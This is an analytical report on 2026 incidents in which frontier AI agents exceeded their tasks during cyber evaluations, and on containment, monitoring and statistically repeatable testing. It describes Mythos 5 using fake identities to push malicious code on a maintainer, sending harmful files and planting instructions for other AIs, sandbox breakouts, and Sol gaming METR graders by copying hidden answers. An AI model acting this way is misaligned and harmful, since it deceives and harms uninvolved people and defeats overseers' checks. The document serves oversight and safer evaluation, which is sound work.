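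In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one in five of Mythos 5's runs and one in 35 of Sol's.

These rates are rough because most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because an agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

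In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. Sol's two actions were milder. In one, according to OpenAI, Sol tried and failed to make a server inside the test reachable from the public internet. UK AISI still counted both actions as unsanctioned, because the task didn't require them and they involved real outside accounts and services.

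UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a maintainer who has to deal with many invented colleagues loses time even if the attack fails. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. One member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated environment built for that purpose.

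The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. UK AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The institute then stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It had taken three days to notice the activity because it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

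UK AISI partly blamed its own test design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. But in other runs, an agent went beyond the task even though its instructions were enough to solve the challenge properly.

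Later experiments suggest that clearer instructions wouldn't have been enough. The institute re-created the test in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far. The Indian Express reports that researchers repeatedly edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but that the model attacked no less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

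Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari. This suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour, but the 83% doesn't predict how often it would misbehave in an ordinary test, because Anthropic started from a run that had ended in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models, so testers can't avoid the risk by being careful with only one model. UK AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

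### The pauses in testing

After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its internal ones. The company announced on August 31 that the outside tests had resumed, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic had built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

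UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. It could still do some work on new models, such as its simulated test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its assigned scope. But developers planning a release in August or September couldn't get the highest-risk evaluations. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 in September, UK AISI couldn't have run those evaluations on it until about October.

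Under the American framework, a pause of several weeks could use up nearly all of the government's 30 days with a model. The developer would then have to delay its release or go ahead with fewer checks.

### UK AISI's changes

In August, UK AISI promised changes to internet access, live monitoring and test design before it would resume its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. The institute described this as the first phase of the work.

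Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. The institute also planned finer controls inside its ranges over what agents can connect to. It already had such controls in all its evaluations except the range tests, the only kind in which it told models to attack. The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

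Live monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. This is harder in a cyber test than in most others, because the monitor has to let the model attack the range while stopping it from attacking anything else. Tight network controls make this easier. If a test doesn't require outside network access, any attempt to connect to an outside system is suspicious, and the monitor doesn't have to work out what the model intended.

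The third change is in test design. Designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, so they limit in advance how far it could get. They also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. That should improve the results as well as safety, because failure on an impossible task doesn't measure a model's ability.

### The ten federal practices

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued guidance with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies drew on NIST's existing guidance for computer-security incidents and on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. The table summarises the main recommendations, as reported by The Vanguard USA.

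| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Give each agent only the access its task needs. Use single-use machines where possible. Allow connections only to an approved list, through a monitored gateway. Attack the controls to test them. Work with outside auditors. Start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. |
| Detection | Define what each agent may do. Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits. Test the monitors. |
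| Response | Have a shutdown policy for unintended activity, failed controls and monitors that stop working. Preserve the model and environment for investigators. |
| Recovery | Check monitors, logs, connection limits and shutdown mechanisms before restarting. |
| Reporting | Meet legal reporting duties. Voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. |

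An approved list of connections would have helped UK AISI in July only if the institute had drawn it up carefully. Mythos 5 approached the maintainer on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools a tester might want an agent to download. Allowing the whole site would have permitted both the downloads and the contact with the maintainer. The gateway would have to let agents fetch files without letting them create accounts or post messages.

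The agencies' definition of a control incident covers limits that an operator has left "implicit", which is useful because UK AISI had never told its agents not to deceive strangers. The definition fits Irregular's accident less well. The model attacked a target with the name the testers had given it, so it was arguably following instructions, and the harm came from the testers' mistake. This distinction would matter little to the people who ran the real website. A reporting system intended to prevent such harm should cover testers' mistakes as clearly as models' disobedience.

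The practices are also voluntary, and CAISI, one of the two bodies that would receive the reports, had no permanent director. Still, requiring leaders to approve each start or restart seems valuable, because it makes specific people decide whether an earlier risk judgement still holds for a stronger model, a step UK AISI took too late.

### What containment costs in realism

A model without internet access can't fetch a tool or read a manual that the testers didn't supply. It may then fail a task that a real attacker could complete with the same model, and the testers will underestimate the danger. They can reduce this problem by providing local copies of common tools and documentation, but they can't predict everything a model will need.

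The Zero Energy range suggests that the loss is tolerable, at least for the strongest models. Both Astra models solved it without an internet connection and built the tools they lacked. A missing tool might matter more to a weaker model that couldn't write its own.

The router mistake in Zero Energy gave the models a shortcut inside the range but didn't connect them to the outside world. Some configuration errors are probably unavoidable in networks this complicated, but good containment keeps them from harming anyone outside, even when they spoil a result.

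People are harder to replace in a test. Many real intrusions begin when someone opens a file or gives away a password, but testers can't let a model practise on strangers. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy had no real users, so it couldn't show how well a model would deceive them. Testers can use simulated users or consenting volunteers, though a model may realise that it is in a test. In an experiment published in April, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

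Simulated tests may be good evidence of bad behaviour even if a model attacks more freely when it thinks the people involved aren't real. Mythos 5 attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

How strictly to isolate a test also depends on how well the isolation works. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face intrusion, in August, included cutting its models' internet connections, except some kept for services such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had other AI agents attack these services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. The company paused its most advanced training in late September after another breakout,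 and resumed it in October with no internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says even a strong sandbox shouldn't be the only protection, so the company now also monitors its frontier models in most settings.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the monitored gateway in the federal practices could become a target for a very capable model. For the strongest models, testers should probably use a sealed network with local copies of tools, and open a connection only when the test's purpose depends on it. UK AISI wanted internet access mainly to download tools, so this approach would have lost little in July.

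### Who answers for the harm

Willison (2026) wrote that in the July incident the British institute "accidentally attacked other companies". This wording places responsibility on the people who ran the test, and it has to start with them because a model can't apologise, repair a system or pay for damage. But most outside tests involve at least two organisations. The developer supplies the model and agrees to reduce its safeguards, while the tester builds the environment and sets the task.

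Testers have so far dealt with the consequences case by case. UK AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other affected parties. Anthropic notified the organisations in its four cases, and Irregular repaired its environment and sent its own notices. Some notices came very late. Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months after its model gained access to someone else's system.

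A fair starting rule would be that whoever controls the test network is responsible for what leaves it. OpenAI would be responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, Irregular for its configuration mistake and UK AISI for its decision to leave internet access on. The developer would still share responsibility if it knew a model was prone to straying from its task and failed to warn the tester. Such warnings matter because, in Anthropic's replays, the same test was much more dangerous with Mythos 5 than with the other models.

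A developer may also be able to spot trouble sooner. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic had monitored UK AISI's runs in the same way, someone might have stopped them on the first day. But a government tester with secret tasks has good reason not to let the developer watch. A tester that does this has to monitor the runs equally well itself, and should have to show that it can before it receives a model with its safeguards off.

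Contracts could settle more of this in advance. An SC Media commentary points out that contracts usually specify the targets, exclusions and conditions for stopping a test, but assume that the environment works as both sides expect. It proposes that each test leave a record that lets the customer check, months later, whether its runs went through a faulty configuration. Reliable records of this kind might have spared Anthropic much of its search through 481 million transcripts. Agreements between developers and government institutes need the same provision. They should also name who can shut a test down and who must report an accident, because otherwise each side may assume that the other has done it.

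A Senate bill described by The Vanguard USA would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. That could cover the biggest developers, but it might not cover a small testing contractor, and it would not cover a British government institute, which would not be a supplier.

Independent investigation also depends on consent. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face intrusion together, and METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents. UK AISI planned to have METR review its own incidents. But as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. Relying heavily on METR is also risky, because it has limited staff and needs the companies' cooperation for its other research.

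UK AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem and was frank about its own mistakes. If one of the NSA's classified tests went wrong in the same way, the people affected might never learn where the attack came from.

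## What a repeatable testing process requires

OpenAI called for a "repeatable process" in June 2026, while it was waiting for officials to decide who could use GPT-5.6. It presumably wanted a procedure with the same steps, deadlines and criteria for every developer. Testers also need repeatable measurements, which means that people who test the same model under the same conditions get the same result, apart from chance variation.

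A testing process can have a repeatable measurement without a repeatable procedure, or the reverse. UK AISI has used the same token limit and a simple harness for long enough to plot a trend, which makes its short hacking tasks a fairly repeatable measurement. But it can't make developers submit their models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. The American AI Security Act would do more to standardize procedure than measurement. Every covered developer would face a review of the same length, but two NSA teams with different harnesses could give equally capable models different scores. One developer might then face restrictions that the other avoided, even though both had followed the same steps.

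### The conditions behind a score

American guidance on measurement is at an early stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The guide, NIST AI 800-2, covers benchmarks that software can score without a person judging each answer. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guide asks testers to write down what they are trying to measure, report a margin of error with each score, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark.

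In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States and Britain, published more practical detail in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide doesn't formally cover tests of agents, which include most cyber tests, but it says many of its practices apply to them anyway.

The network wants testers to score every model's answers the same way. It is more flexible about the prompts and settings used to obtain those answers, because instructions that suit one model may get poor results from another.

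This suggests publishing two scores for a cyber test. The first would come from a fixed harness and token budget, so that readers could compare models. The second would come from the best harness testers could build and a large budget, to find out how dangerous the model is. Running both tests costs more, but one score can't serve both purposes well. UK AISI's trend measure is a score of the first kind, and OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra were closer to the second.

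Each score also needs a label identifying the exact checkpoint and the safeguards that were on. The label should list refusal training, classifiers and monitoring separately, since a tester can switch off one and leave the others on. Even careful testers omit some of these details. METR (2026) reports receiving two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one, but doesn't state which it used for its main measurement.

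A checkpoint can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it. Some hosts compress a model to save money, and some limit how much text it can take in at once. The network therefore advises testers to name the host and to run a small sample first to see whether the scores roughly match published ones. With a closed model, the developer could give testers a digital fingerprint of the model file and later confirm that the released version has the same one. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer about which file its servers were running.

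Minor settings can affect a score as much as the choice of model. One is temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% at a temperature of zero and 31.4% at one, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at the two temperatures used for it. Because the effect varies by model, a tester who doesn't know the temperature can't correct for it with a general rule.

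Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove chance. Across all the set-ups, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Tiny differences in how the computers did the arithmetic could make an agent's text diverge from one run to the next, often within the first few percent.

Differences in token budget are easier to adjust for after a test has been run. UK AISI plots the number of steps a model has completed against the tokens it has used, so a reader can take a run with a limit of 100 million tokens and see how far the model had got at 10 million. The comparison is approximate, because a model told it has a large budget may work differently.

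UK AISI's Inspect software makes much of this record-keeping routine. It gives testers a standard way to send tasks to a model, handle errors and save logs, and it comes with many public benchmarks. Two institutes that use it can exchange tasks and check each other's logs more easily than if each had written its own software. But they can still choose different tools, budgets and instructions, so using the same software doesn't make their scores comparable.

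The network also recommends giving tests version numbers, with a new main number for any significant design change. With a version number and a count of all attempts, readers could tell why UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differed between accounts.

### One set of runs and three time horizons

The scoring rule can change a result even more than the settings can. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol copied hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

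METR calculated the length of task that Sol could complete half the time under three different rules.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

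The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though Sol's behavior was the same for both. Leaving out the affected attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A government with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would have placed Sol below it under one rule and above it under the other two.

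METR already had a standard rule, which gave it a principled reason to treat 11.3 hours as its main estimate. A tester without a standard rule could choose one after seeing the results. Publishing the other two figures was also good practice, because it showed readers how little they could conclude from the main estimate.

The right rule for a cyber test is less obvious. In a programming test, stealing the answer shows nothing about programming skill. But a model that breaks into the grading software during a cyber test has shown real hacking ability, even if it skipped the flaw the testers planted.

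Other kinds of cheating require little skill. In 2025, NIST reported that CAISI had searched its old test logs and found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking exercises online. It also found models that crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. The figure for Cybench was 0.3%.

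A sensible rule for cyber tests would be to count all of these as failures in the main score and report each kind separately, so that readers could see whether a model had looked up an answer or broken out of the exercise. Testers would also have to use the same cheating detector for every model, because a weaker detector lets more false successes through. METR thinks a model's cheating rate can still change with the wording of a task and the instructions in the harness.

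### How many attempts a comparison needs

UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, giving each ten attempts. The older checkpoint finished it three times and the newer one six times. The newer one seems twice as good, but ten attempts each are too few to establish this.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a small number of successes, puts the true success rate between about 11% and 60% for the older checkpoint and between about 31% and 83% for the newer one. The ranges overlap a great deal.

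Fisher's exact test compares the checkpoints directly. If they were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they treat a difference as real.

This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on testing AI hacking agents, warns against drawing that conclusion from few runs. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per checkpoint would produce a significant result in Fisher's test only about one time in eight. In UK AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never had. The newer checkpoint is probably the better model, but the score on The Last Ones adds only modest support.

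To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60%, testers need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. The usual formula gives:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.45 is the average of the two success rates. Fisher's test is a little stricter and would need closer to 50 attempts.

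With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 42 attempts can use up to 4.2 billion tokens, or 8.4 billion across both checkpoints. The 20 attempts that UK AISI reported had a combined limit of 2 billion. A model that finishes an attempt early uses fewer tokens.

Money is not the main obstacle. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so all 84 would cost about $7,100 at that rate. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 42 such runs would take about 75 days one after another, but only a few days in parallel if the tester has enough machines. Reading the logs for signs of cheating would probably take longer than the runs.

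Smaller differences soon take too many attempts to detect this way. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes nearly 390 attempts with each model. The same arithmetic applies to large benchmarks, where halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about nine full runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

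Testers often need fewer attempts if they count the steps a model completes. Recording that a run on The Last Ones stopped at step 28 of 32 gives more information than recording only that it failed, so the average number of steps completed usually distinguishes two models in fewer runs than a count of complete attacks does. UK AISI publishes these averages with the results of the lowest and highest runs. Publishing the standard deviation as well would help other researchers work out how many runs they need.

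Many safety decisions don't require a comparison. If officials want to know whether a model can finish a range, one genuine success is enough. Ruling the ability out takes far more attempts. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, an attacker who can pay for 20 attempts would very probably succeed at least once. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to put the rate below 5%. A developer that rules out a dangerous ability should therefore say how many attempts it made, which OpenAI didn't do for VulnLMP.

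More attempts also can't make up for too few tasks. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would give a precise estimate of how often a model can break into that network, but little information about how it would do against another. In February 2026 NIST published a statistical guide, NIST AI 800-3, which separates accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions in general. Executive Gov explains that the two can differ and need different calculations. NIST recommends a kind of statistical model that often gives a more precise margin of error than current methods. UK AISI already allows for both kinds of uncertainty in its time horizons by recalculating each one 1,000 times from random selections of its tasks and runs.

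Finally, testers have to agree on how to combine the results of repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with one of two harnesses, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Because these methods give such different scores, readers can't directly compare OpenAI's cyber range results, which count the best of 16 attempts, with UK AISI's averages.

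CAISI's draft guide treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. A group of Princeton researchers argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. They point out that two models can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Companies that want dependable software would prefer the first model, because they can learn what it can't do and plan around it. For cyber risk, the second model is more worrying because an attacker can try again.

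### The steps every developer would follow

A repeatable process starts with a rule that developers can use themselves to decide which models need testing. They can't do this with the threshold in Executive Order 14409 because it is classified. One solution is a cheap public screen, such as whether a model can finish The Last Ones at least once, followed by classified tests for the models that pass. The screen would catch a very capable model from a small company, which a limit based on spending would miss. It would also work for open models if the government decided to include them.

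The procedure also needs both a minimum and a maximum testing time, unlike the order's 30-day window. The clock should start when the testers have a working checkpoint and the promised access, and stop if the developer replaces the checkpoint or an accident forces a pause. Testers might spend the first week on automated tests, the next two on work by specialists, and the last on checking repairs.

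Officials should fix the threshold before they see any scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a report state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would disprove its conclusion, and whether the testers registered those conditions beforehand. A classified threshold can also meet this standard if the NSA deposits a dated copy with an inspector or a congressional committee.

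Numerical thresholds have drawbacks. A developer could aim to score just below the threshold, and a model that scores 59% is not meaningfully safer than one that scores 61% when the margin of error is ten points. It therefore seems better to require specified safeguards and a closer review for a score above the threshold, and more attempts for a score within the margin of error. Officials would still use judgement, but every developer would know in advance when they would use it.

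Developers need a way to dispute a result. They might show that the testers had the wrong checkpoint, that a grader was faulty or that a supposed case of cheating was a legitimate solution. If the benchmark is classified, the developer can't inspect the grader. The Federation of American Scientists proposes research centres as outside assessors, and these centres could re-score a disputed run within a few days without showing the developer the tasks.

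Retesting is harder to arrange, because developers update their models constantly. Fully reviewing every update would be impractical, but without any review, testers would have missed the improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. A short standard set of tasks could help testers decide which updates need more attention. It should contain many small tasks, because detecting a moderate change with a single range takes too many attempts. UK AISI's 70 comparison tasks, at five attempts each, give 350 results, which is roughly enough to tell an average score of 60% from one of 70%. At 2.5 million tokens an attempt, this would use fewer tokens than nine full attempts at a range. The set would need harder tasks than UK AISI's present ones, which the best models nearly always solve.

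A change outside the model should also count. If a developer relaxes a classifier or gives the model better tools, customers may be able to do things with the same checkpoint that they couldn't do at launch.

STREAM is a good starting point for the reporting format. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and it includes a three-page template. They designed it for chemical and biological tests but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber. A report that follows STREAM gives the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the margin of error. It also includes how long people had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. A record of disagreements would have been useful for Astra, since OpenAI and Irregular gave such different accounts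 of its success against hardened targets.

STREAM assesses how well a report describes a test, not the quality of the test itself. A thorough report on a poor benchmark could do well, although readers would at least be able to see the benchmark's flaws.

A test can be reported in a standard form even if parts of it must stay secret. Where details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. CAISI could likewise publish a test's dates, checkpoint, number of attempts and overall finding without revealing any of the tasks.

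A report should also state who could change it before publication. METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of Sol, and that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Other outside testers should be as open about the terms of their access and review.

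### Keeping the rules while changing the tasks

A serious objection to any standard test is that it soon stops working. Models learn public tasks during training, as Astra apparently did with some of the flaws in ExploitBench. Developers may also tune a model for a test they know regulators will use. Even when nobody cheats, models improve until they all get nearly full marks. Officials would have learned almost nothing about the best models of late 2026 from a procedure whose tasks had not changed since 2025.

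Withholding the tasks solves part of this problem. In July 2026 NIST started a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), developers can volunteer their models for testing on data the models haven't seen, and NIST supplies the same data and scoring methods for all of them. The programme doesn't cover hacking yet. Its first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

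The same approach would be awkward for frontier models, because a developer that hosts its own model during the test could keep a copy of each withheld task. A contract could forbid developers from storing the tasks or training on them, and testers could retire each task after a few uses in case a developer breaks the contract.

Testers will also overstate a model's ability if they adjust a harness until the model does well on certain tasks and then report its score on those same tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% for adjustments and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This split works for a suite of several hundred tasks, but UK AISI's comparison set has just eight expert tasks, which would leave about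 two for the final score.

Replacing tasks regularly answers the objection more completely. Testers would keep the rules for choosing tasks, the scoring, the standard harness and the reporting format, and change only the tasks. OpenAI's test of Astra on 20 newly disclosed browser flaws was a step in this direction. A government institute could make a similar set every few months, with the same rule about how severe and recent the flaws must be.

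NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stable, general method for organisations that want to assess how AI systems perform in real use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building customised assessments. The framework should help a hospital or a bank design a sensible test of its own. But if organisations design different tasks, following the same four stages won't by itself make their scores comparable.

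When testers change the tasks, the new set may be easier than the last, which would make every model seem to have improved. Testers can check for this by giving both sets to the same older models, as Irregular did when it ran Sol on two versions of FrontierCyber. CAISI's scale for comparing models relies on the same kind of overlap.

Developers would have to keep a few old models available for years, with their settings and safeguards unchanged. The old models also have to get mid-range scores on the new tasks, because a model that fails them all shows only that the tasks are hard. Institutes should therefore replace a test before it is completely saturated, perhaps once the leading models pass 80%, and run the old and new versions together for at least one generation of models. OpenAI did not do this with VulnLMP.

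Even a well-run series of this kind measures only the abilities that somebody has thought to include, and a new model may have others, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Testers should therefore keep part of every review, perhaps a week of the 30 days, for specialists to explore the model without a script. Testers couldn't fairly compare those results between models, but they could use them to decide what to put in the next set of tasks.
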